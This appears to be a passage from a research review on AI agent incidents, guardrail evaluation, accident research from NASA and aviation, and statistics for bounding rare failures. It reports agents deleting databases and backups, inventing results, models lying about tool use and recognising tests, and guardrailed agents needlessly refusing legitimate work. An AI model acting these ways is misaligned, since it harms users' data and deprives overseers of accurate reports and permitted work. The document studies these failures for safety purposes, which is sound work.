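| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough for 54 coding incidents, so the rules had some breadth. But every task in the second and third rounds had already appeared in the first, so the experiment shows that AIR prevents repeats without showing whether it prevents new kinds of failure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a qualitatively different risk usually needs another rule.

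The researchers also helped AIR recognise incidents in the main tests by writing the detection rules from the datasets' descriptions of each risk. An organisation would have no such description of a failure it had never imagined. AIR has a serious weakness against severe failures, because it writes its guardrail only after harm has occurred. The researchers judged that the agent could not undo the effects in 18 of the 25 categories of coding risk.

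*AgentGuard* provides a somewhat harder test. The researchers drew its 15 guardrails from failures on one group of tasks and tried them on 100 others. Abnormal runs, such as those in which the agent changed unrelated files or invented a result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7% of the total, and entirely correct runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But agents needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the guardrails and in none without them.

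These guardrails are written instructions, so rules in a prompt can help. They may have done better than a restated prohibition because each covers a specific situation and gives the agent a safe alternative. The new tasks contained the same kinds of planted problems as the old ones, including unsafe requests, missing files and ambiguous instructions. The retest of Anthropic's auto mode on unseen attacks was similar in this respect. None of the three experiments shows whether rules drawn from accidental deletions, for instance, would help against an agent that leaks data or spends money.

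Automatic tests are a narrower tool, but they can keep a fix from being undone. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) turned six recorded failures into tests that run whenever the code changes. They then damaged the fixes in 192 small ways. The tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through again. But no test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of the changes, because they made no difference to the result for the one input in each recording. The models' outputs were simulated, so these tests examine the code around an agent rather than its decisions.

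### When a rule is no longer needed

Rules also accumulate. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, rule text grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in six weeks, despite a large cut midway. To find out which fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without their fixes.

The agent forgot to update counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, but in neither of the two completed runs with one. Three other failures did not occur even without their fixes, and the agent declined the fifth task. On an older model, the agent overestimated time in two of three runs with a written rule against exaggerated estimates and in two of three without it.

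Replays like these give teams a better reason to loosen a control than the absence of a disaster does, and 30 runs cost only about $3.55. But three clean runs are weak evidence about an agent whose choices vary from run to run. In the replay of a destructive command, the agent never attempted the command, so the guard had nothing to block. It would be reasonable to retire a rule about punctuation after three clean runs, but not a guard against irreversible deletion.

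## Accident research in other industries: near misses and the normalization of deviance

NASA inspected the space shuttle after every flight and analysed any damage before the next launch, which is much more than most teams do before they loosen a control on an agent. It still lost two crews to faults its engineers had known about for years. Accident researchers have studied why capable organisations misjudge such warnings, and whether fixing the causes of small accidents prevents large ones.

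### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

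A presidential commission described managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same view, because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explains how the records changed her mind. She found that NASA had repeated roughly the same sequence for years:

1. An anomaly departed from the design. Engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which was not supposed to happen at all.
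2. They treated the damage as a possible danger and analysed it.
3. They concluded that the joint could tolerate that much erosion, and NASA officially accepted the risk.
4. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.
5. The accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next anomaly. When worse damage appeared, the engineers went through the same steps and raised the limit.

The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because several undamaged flights followed a damaged one. Others seemed weak, because they came from conditions that engineers thought unlikely to recur. Once erosion became frequent, it seemed routine. Senior managers saw very little of the uncertainty. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but the top-level review had only two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because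 the organisation's structure kept the problem from senior managers even though nobody concealed it.

Vaughan worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with the people involved. To test the misconduct theory, she picked the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that in all three cases the actions had complied with NASA's rules. For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction. The commission thought he had ignored it, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording an extra review.

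The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. He was struck by the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedure required it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also produced the analyses that justified earlier flights. They and their managers had agreed that the boosters were safe enough to fly. The commission missed much of this partly because it had little time and already knew the outcome. Of the 15 working engineers who joined the discussion the day before the launch, it called only the seven who had objected.

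The documents are strong evidence against a knowing gamble in the years before 1986, but weaker evidence about how much freedom people had to act differently. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most vigorously to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." Her other interviewees accepted her interpretation, but it cleared several of them of misconduct, so their agreement adds only a little support.

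Other writers often use her term for something else. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applies it to flagrant violations by people who know better. The distinction affects the remedy, because an organisation can discipline an engineer who knowingly switches off a guard, but discipline won't help when a team follows its review process and sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion.

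### Columbia: the same pattern 17 years later

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam may have come loose on every mission, although the design did not allow for it. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable images.

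NASA routinely replaced damaged tiles between shuttle flights, so it came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers called them "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, the largest foam strike so far damaged one of the boosters. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier strikes of that kind and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what such a piece of foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

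NASA acted on faults only when they had an obvious connection to losing a shuttle. It grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked metal parts. Before both shuttle disasters, people had seen the cause in milder incidents and discounted it, so a search of NASA's records would have found it.

The Columbia case also gives reason to doubt fixes made after a disaster. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes what NASA changed after Challenger. It replaced managers, improved its tracking of anomalies and brought more engineers and astronauts into launch reviews. It also set up a safety office, but without the direct authority the commission had asked for, and the safety staff at each space centre were still funded by the programmes they were checking. Later budget cuts undid other improvements. NASA also introduced the "in-family" label after Challenger so that unfamiliar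 problems would get more attention, but as a result familiar ones, including foam, got less.

Columbia is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory. She testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, and the investigators systematically compared their findings with hers. The foam records would be just as troubling without her concepts, but a different team might have given more weight to other causes.

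### Do small accidents predict large ones?

H. W. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this ratio as a triangle. Heinrich also held that harmless accidents generally have the same main causes as major injuries, so the many small events offer the best clues for preventing the few large ones. This idea, which comes from his 1931 work, is known as the common cause hypothesis.

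Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, found that nobody could check Heinrich's figures. A co-author who worked on a later edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich's description of the 330 accidents also changed without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. The claim that the ratio came from more than 5,000 cases first appeared in the fourth edition, 28 years after the first. At 300 in every 330, more than 4,500 of those cases would have been no-injury accidents, which few companies kept on file.

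The ratio also can't apply to every kind of accident. Manuele's example is a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor. If Heinrich's figures applied, the worker would have a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt. The top of Heinrich's triangle is a "major injury", which meant any case reported to an insurer or the state. Many safety managers misread it as a death, though it could be much milder.

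Even if the ratio were correct, reducing small accidents would not necessarily prevent large ones. A warehouse might record 300 cut hands a year and ten forklift near-collisions, each with a 1% chance of killing someone. If gloves prevent half the cuts, recorded incidents fall by 48%, but the risk of a death stays the same.

American insurance claims show a milder version of this. Between 1999 and 2003, claims of all sizes became less frequent, but those above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as those below $2,000. Manuele rightly concludes that severity does not fall in step with frequency. But serious claims did fall, so the figures don't show that the work on smaller accidents was useless.

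Manuele goes further and argues that many serious injuries are unique events, with few similar incidents in earlier records. He bases this mainly on his own experience, including more than 1,700 investigation reports. He also says about 80% of those reports gave inadequate information about causes. With records that poor, an earlier incident with the same cause could easily go unrecognised.

Later tests are more favourable to Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) followed more than 25,000 American workplaces over 13 years. Those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death over time, and more severe incidents were a stronger sign of danger than milder ones. The results formed a triangle only under some ways of dividing incidents by severity. The study did not test whether small and large accidents had the same causes.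 Poor management or dangerous work could produce more of both. Minor incidents would then be a useful warning, even if preventing them individually saved no lives.

In a 2004 paper on British railways, Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, events that caused only damage, and events that injured or killed people. Only three of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions across the three groups. This is some of the best evidence for the common cause hypothesis, but the types of cause are broad. Two events can both involve "poor communication" even if no single fix would have prevented both. The root-cause labels in the ROGUE-AI experiments had the same weakness.

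### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. While restarting a unit, operators had overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid overflowed into an old venting system, sprayed from a stack and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. Those who died were in and around temporary trailers nearby.

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of its safety. A separate panel under former Secretary of State James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and similarly concluded in 2007 that BP had been treating better injury figures as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Injury figures mostly count falls, cuts and strains, and the measures that prevent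 many of these, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

However, the refinery had already had smaller incidents that could have ended in an explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found at least eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same type of venting system between 1994 and 2004, and the refinery had not taken effective action after them. Operators had also often let the liquid in the tower rise too high during earlier restarts. Texas City is therefore a good argument against judging the risk of disaster by total accident counts, but a poor one against learning from incidents like these.

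Manuele makes a similar exception for frequent accidents that involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. For AI agents, the equivalent of the energy source is probably the authority the agent held. A company's agents could give fewer wrong answers and fail fewer jobs while the risk of a destroyed database stayed the same. The company would learn more about that risk from one harmless attempt to use an administrator's key than from a hundred formatting errors.

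### What people learn from a lucky escape

A near miss shows that something dangerous happened and that nobody was hurt. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied which of these two facts people remember, in experiments published in *Management Science* in 2008. In one, students and NASA staff judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. Ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to those of the successful manager than to those of the manager whose mission failed.

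In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a forecast dust storm or wait. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. They felt that driving was less risky and were more willing to do it than participants without that history, although both groups had the same information about the chance of damage. The instructions gave participants no reason to distrust the stated odds, though someone who did might reasonably have treated the earlier storms as evidence.

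In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. People took fewer precautions the next time if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and for people with different amounts of experience. Most of the decisions were about written scenarios, so the results don't show how large the effect is in a real control room.

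Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. An airline's safety improved after its own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that lacked a clear warning. NASA acted in much the same way when it stopped flights for cracked metal parts but not for foam.

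Madsen and Vinit Desai found in 2010 that organisations launching rockets into orbit also learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer. They counted an organisation as having learned if its later launches were more likely to succeed. The finding supports incident-driven design, since visible failures evidently help organisations improve. It also implies that organisations learn comparatively little from a long run of successes about what could still go wrong.

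The agent deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all ended with the data restored. "We got everything back" is an accurate summary, but it encourages the reaction that Dillon and Tinsley observed. Postmortems that also state what the company would have lost if the recovery had failed would probably prompt a better response. This takes one sentence, and it helps most with failures whose danger is easy to overlook.

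### Why commercial aviation became so safe

Aviation is the strongest counterexample to the claim that learning from incidents doesn't protect against severe failures. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without an accident that killed more than one person. During that time, they investigated accidents, collected reports of minor mistakes and repeatedly changed procedures in response. Their record suggests that small incidents do sometimes reveal the causes of disasters.

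The crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974 led to the American system of voluntary reporting. The plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Owners of AI agents are in much the same position today. For example, the earlier forum post about Railway's unprotected deletion command did not protect PocketOS.

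In 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the airlines and the FAA, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

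Incident reporting is only one reason flying became safer. Jet engines, simulators, better navigation and collision-warning systems also helped, and manufacturers must analyse possible failures before an aircraft carries passengers. We can't observe how aviation would have developed without incident reports, so their separate effect is hard to measure. But the airline study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley links particular accidents and near misses to later improvement, which suggests that the reports played more than a minor part.

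The aviation safety system has also failed when some of the conditions it depends on weakened. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers had overruled their engineers' concerns. The first crash did not lead to a fix in time to prevent the second.

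In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which airplanes and helicopters had come fairly close to each other there. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These near misses were on record and involved the same hazard as the collision, but the helicopter route had stayed open. Collecting reports is of little use unless someone is responsible for looking for patterns in them and has the authority to act.

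Agent deployment shares some of the conditions that made aviation's approach work:

| Condition | In aviation | In agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | A neutral body collects reports, removes names and can't punish anyone | Mostly missing, since reporting laws concentrate on serious harm |
| Independent investigation | A public board investigates and publishes its findings | Rare and by invitation, as after the attack on Hugging Face |
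| Stable technology | An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so old lessons still apply | Weak for an agent's judgment, which can change with each model. Better for credentials, backups and network limits |
| Shared fixes | A regulator can order the same repair on every aircraft of a type | Partial. A vendor can update all its customers at once, but not the customers of its competitors |

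Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards because they are on board, while an engineer who gives an agent too much access may never meet the people it harms. But agent failures are easier to recreate than aircraft failures, so a team can test a fix dozens of times in an afternoon, and software vendors can distribute it in hours. Anthropic's auto mode, which draws on a log of mistakes by the company's own agents, already resembles a small part of the aviation system, but it has no way to add other companies' near misses to the log.

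The missing conditions are mostly institutional, and governments and companies could create them. The speed at which AI models change is a harder problem. A lesson about a 737 remained useful because the next day's 737 was almost the same machine. A lesson about how a model behaves may not apply to the next one, though a lesson about what an agent could access lasts longer. Organisations should therefore ask what the agent was able to do in an incident, as well as why it did it.

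### Applying the idea to AI companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in a 2025 essay. Willison (2025) quotes the essay's main argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger observes that companies let model output trigger consequential actions even though it is unreliable and attackers can manipulate it. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security and sometimes drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

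The first part of Rehberger's argument is an observation that others can check, and the figures on approval prompts fit it. The second part is his inference about why companies relax controls. Some companies have better reasons than the one he infers. Anthropic, for example, replaced approval prompts with a classifier that had outperformed people in tests. Rehberger's explanation is most convincing where a company removes a check without testing a replacement.

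Barkett and colleagues make a broader claim about the companies that develop AI. From Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, they draw four mechanisms and argue that all four are already at work in AI:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies and between countries makes safety work look like a delay, so people who want caution have to prove that it is necessary.
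- **False assurance from prior success.** Each model released without a catastrophe makes the next release easier to approve.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety staff, product teams and leaders have different information, so concerns may not reach the people who decide.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write, carry out and enforce most of the safety rules that apply to them.

Much of their evidence consists of general features of the industry, such as competition and the departure of safety researchers. They acknowledge that they link these features to a coming disaster by analogy. The same facts are consistent with companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and nobody can yet tell with confidence whether the companies are learning or heading for disaster.

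OpenAI's record before the attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence than the analogy. What the June responders knew about the message board never reached the people who restarted the evaluations in July, which closely matches structural secrecy. The record matches the full sequence at NASA less closely, because that sequence took years and involved formal analyses that repeatedly raised the limit, while OpenAI's warnings all came within about two months. Anthropic's published examples of milder misbehaviour are closer to NASA's recurring anomalies, though the company described them as problems rather than declaring them acceptable.

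It is also hard to decide what counts as deviance. NASA had a written design that allowed no erosion, so investigators could measure how far the agency had drifted from it. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI has no mature standard like this, so industry practice becomes the baseline. A company that has never said which systems its agents may access can't notice that it has started allowing more. A written limit would therefore be useful even before anybody enforces it.

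The most serious weakness in this literature is that it mainly studies organisations that failed. Production pressure, past success and divided information are common in large organisations, and most don't have a disaster in any given year. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 companies have all these features and that nine of them suffer a severe failure, while one of the other 100 does. Nine out of ten failures would have come from companies with these features, but the risk would be 1% in both groups. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

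Researchers have also studied successes, but less often. The Columbia board compared NASA with organisations that had managed dangerous technology well, including the US Navy's submarine and nuclear propulsion programmes. Vaughan's later study of air traffic control presents it as a "negative case" because it mostly gets things right (Vaughan, 2024). Comparisons like these can show which habits separate safe organisations from unsafe ones. No equivalent study yet compares companies that have run agents for years without serious harm with companies whose agents have caused it.

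Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Researchers could compare successive versions of the companies' published safety policies and note when each rule became stricter or looser. The changes should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, whereas rules should loosen after a competitor's release or another commercial event if they are normalizing deviance. The two explanations may be hard to separate, because safety findings and commercial events often occur in the same month, and a company can always cite a safety finding for a change it wanted anyway.

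An organisation could run a smaller version of this test on its own agent controls by checking the reason it recorded each time it loosened one. If the only recorded reason is that nothing has gone wrong, the organisation is reasoning as NASA did about its O-rings.

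## Statistics: what a record of small incidents can say about rare severe ones

When an organisation loosens a control because nothing has gone wrong, it has some evidence for doing so, and statisticians can quantify how strong that evidence is. They can also estimate how far a few huge losses might outweigh many small ones, and how likely the next incident is to be of a kind nobody has recorded. The worked examples below are illustrations, not results from the cited studies.

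### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that an agent has the same small probability p of causing a severe failure in every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for p, we get approximately

p = 3/n.

If an agent completes n runs without a severe failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe failure is about 3/n, because at any higher rate there would have been at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is still about 1 in 3,300, or 300 severe failures in a million runs. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

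Small tests can rule out only high rates of harm. When no agent did harm in 15 sessions of a rebuilt incident, Wang and colleagues could conclude only that the harm rate was below about 20%. Thirty sessions without harm lowered that limit to 11%. These figures are upper limits rather than best guesses, and the true rate may be far lower.

Even a low failure rate matters if there are enough runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in that number.

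Engineers of safety-critical software met the same limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run cleanly for a time t₀ will keep doing so. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further clean period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the record is the only evidence, a program that has run without failure has only an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, an agent with 10,000 clean runs has about a 1% chance of getting through the next million without a failure. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than the record. In one example, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure supports a median time to failure of a million hours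 only for someone who already more or less believed that figure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. They would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Few agents need to be that reliable, and developers can run many copies of an agent at once, but somebody has to check every run for harm.

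Companies fix a system after it fails, so it should become safer than its record implies. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. But frequent faults tend to be found first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate by less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

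This pattern is a good argument for incident-driven design where failures are frequent, but a rare severe failure can easily remain possible after many rounds of fixes. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. Engineers therefore need a long period without failures after each change before they can trust the old record again.

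### Why agent runs are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that each run is a separate trial of the same system, which is the assumption that fails most often for agents.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example of how much can depend on whether errors are independent. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Each version makes an error once in a million executions, and the program runs once per second. If the errors are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not, it could be as high as 1 in 100.

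Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so they are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 clean runs, 100 from each of 100 customers, and each customer has its own configuration. If an agent always fails under a dangerous configuration and never under a safe one, the vendor has only 100 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of dangerous configurations is 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be if all 10,000 runs were independent.

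Shared credentials have a similar effect. If 500 agents use one administrator's key, anyone who steals it gains control of everything those agents can reach. The key's clean history counts as one record, however many agents have used it. Attackers also repeat whatever works, so a long period without attacks is weak evidence about what will happen when an agent is attacked.

Controls can also fail together. If an agent wrongly deletes a database in one run out of 3,300, and restoring the backup fails one time in 100, the company should permanently lose its data in only one run out of 330,000, provided the two failures are independent. They weren't independent at PocketOS, where the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups in the same volume.

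The record is even less useful for predicting severe incidents when the model changes, because rates of misbehavior can shift sharply between versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often successive OpenAI models misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model lied about using tools roughly tripled, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, extremist content became almost 18 times as common, though it remained very rare.

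Small changes in what users ask can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

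Ten thousand clean runs with a read-only key provide no direct evidence about what an agent will do with a key that can delete data. When a company widens an agent's permissions, it should restart its count of clean runs for any failure that the old permissions made impossible.

Clean test results may not carry over to real use either, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

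Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely dependable. They mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. For an agent, an independent, tested backup serves the same purpose.

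### When a few large losses outweigh the rest

Even if a company knew how often its agents failed, it would still need to know how much each failure cost. The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses in which a few events account for much of the total. With a minimum loss m and a tail exponent α, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α.

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, losses greater than k times the minimum make up a share of expected loss equal to

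k^(1 − α).

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and an exponent of 1.2, half of all incidents cost less than about $1,800, but the average is $6,000. Losses above $1 million account for about 25% of the expected total. Yet only about one incident in 4,000 is that large, so a record of 100 incidents has about a 2.5% chance of containing one.

The answer changes quickly as the tail gets thinner:

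| Tail exponent | Share of expected loss from losses above 1,000 times the minimum | Chance that 100 incidents include such a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the exponent is 2, a company could reasonably concentrate on its everyday failures, but if it is 1.2, doing so would ignore a quarter of its expected losses. In either case, its first 100 incidents would almost certainly include no loss above $1 million, so the company can't tell from the absence of such a loss which exponent applies.

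An exponent estimated from the smaller losses is too uncertain to show how much the largest losses contribute. If the true exponent is 1.2, an estimate from 100 incidents typically has a 95% margin of error of about 0.24. At the upper end of that range, the largest losses make up about 5% of the expected total, but at the lower end the exponent is below 1 and the formula gives an infinite average loss.

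Some measured tails are that heavy. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette reported an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost in a data breach. The true average must be finite, because only so many people have data that can leak, but the largest breaches dominate the total. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest later found that a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, described the sizes of American breaches well. Both studies measured the number of records lost rather than the money lost, and a leaked email address does less harm than a leaked medical file.

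No comparable measurement exists for agents, because the Agent Incident Registry contains too few financial losses. The assumption that small and large losses lie on the same curve is the most likely to fail. An agent that can spend at most $100 a day can't run up a million-dollar bill, however heavy the tail of the loss distribution looks. If someone gives it access to the company's payment system, its earlier losses are almost useless for estimating the new maximum. The curve also can't show whether small and large failures have the same causes.

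### Kinds of failure nobody has recorded

A company might also want to know how many kinds of failure are missing from its records. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N₁ of the N incidents in a record belong to classes that have appeared only once, the chance that the next incident will belong to a new class is approximately

N₁/N.

A class with only one incident was new when that incident occurred, so if there are many such classes, new classes are still appearing regularly. If every class has dozens of incidents, the record probably includes most of the common classes.

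In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 14 of the 199 eligible incidents are the only one in their class, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 14/199, or about 7%. At that rate, there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the next ten incidents will be of a new kind. Wang and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and there are several reasons to distrust it.

The estimate depends on how finely the classes divide the incidents. Each class here combines a setting with a root cause. Classifying by root cause alone leaves only one class with a single incident, which lowers the estimate to 0.5%. Classifying by setting alone lowers it to zero.

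The formula also assumes that incidents arrive at random from a fixed mix. Of its assumptions, this one fails most clearly for agents. In 2025, 13 of the 63 eligible incidents (21%) had no attacker, compared with 77 of 136 (57%) in the first ten months of 2026. Agents gained new tools and users over that period, and reporting may have changed too. An estimate based mostly on last year's agents can easily be too low for this year's.

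Reporting bias adds to the problem, because the estimate applies to the next incident published, not the next one to occur. Failures that nobody reports would not affect it. Researchers' demonstrations of prompt injection already make up more than a third of the eligible incidents, and more papers on the same attack would lower the estimate without making new kinds of failure less likely.

The estimate also does not measure severity, since a new kind of failure may be trivial and a disaster may belong to a familiar class. Coding agents acted on the wrong target in 21 of the catalogue's incidents, including the DataTalks.Club deletion. If the same mistake permanently destroyed a larger company's data, it would not count as a new class.

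### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

A run with no incident looks the same in a record whether the agent was far from a disaster or very close to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and two other institutions, measured how close a model came to misbehaving on each query and used the closest cases to forecast what would happen with many more queries.

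The method works as follows:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. One way is to ask the same question many times.
2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations, predicts a roughly straight line under fairly general conditions.
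4. Extend the line to forecast the highest score among a much larger number of queries.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. In their tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They also tested whether models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, which is very different from observing an agent at work.

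An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when there would otherwise be none, but the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They also relied on the assumption that test queries came from the same distribution as real ones.

The forecast assumes that the scores keep following a straight line far beyond the test set, and that the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined what happens when these assumptions fail. On real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. The failure measured was mild (a response that begins with an offensive word), but the consistent underestimation is worrying.

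They also point out that if a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method, however good, can predict the rare behaviour from the common queries alone. The same limit applies to the common cause hypothesis, because small incidents can help predict large ones only if the two have something in common.

Their solution is to train the model to make its worst behaviour easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of tasks to forecast the highest risks in a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They applied only the adjustments that would lower a task's risk, so that the model wouldn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid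 world with rare traps. This is promising, but neither task is much like the work of an agent with access to a company's systems.

Other researchers estimate rare probabilities directly through importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted the answers to correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of an answer. The method required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

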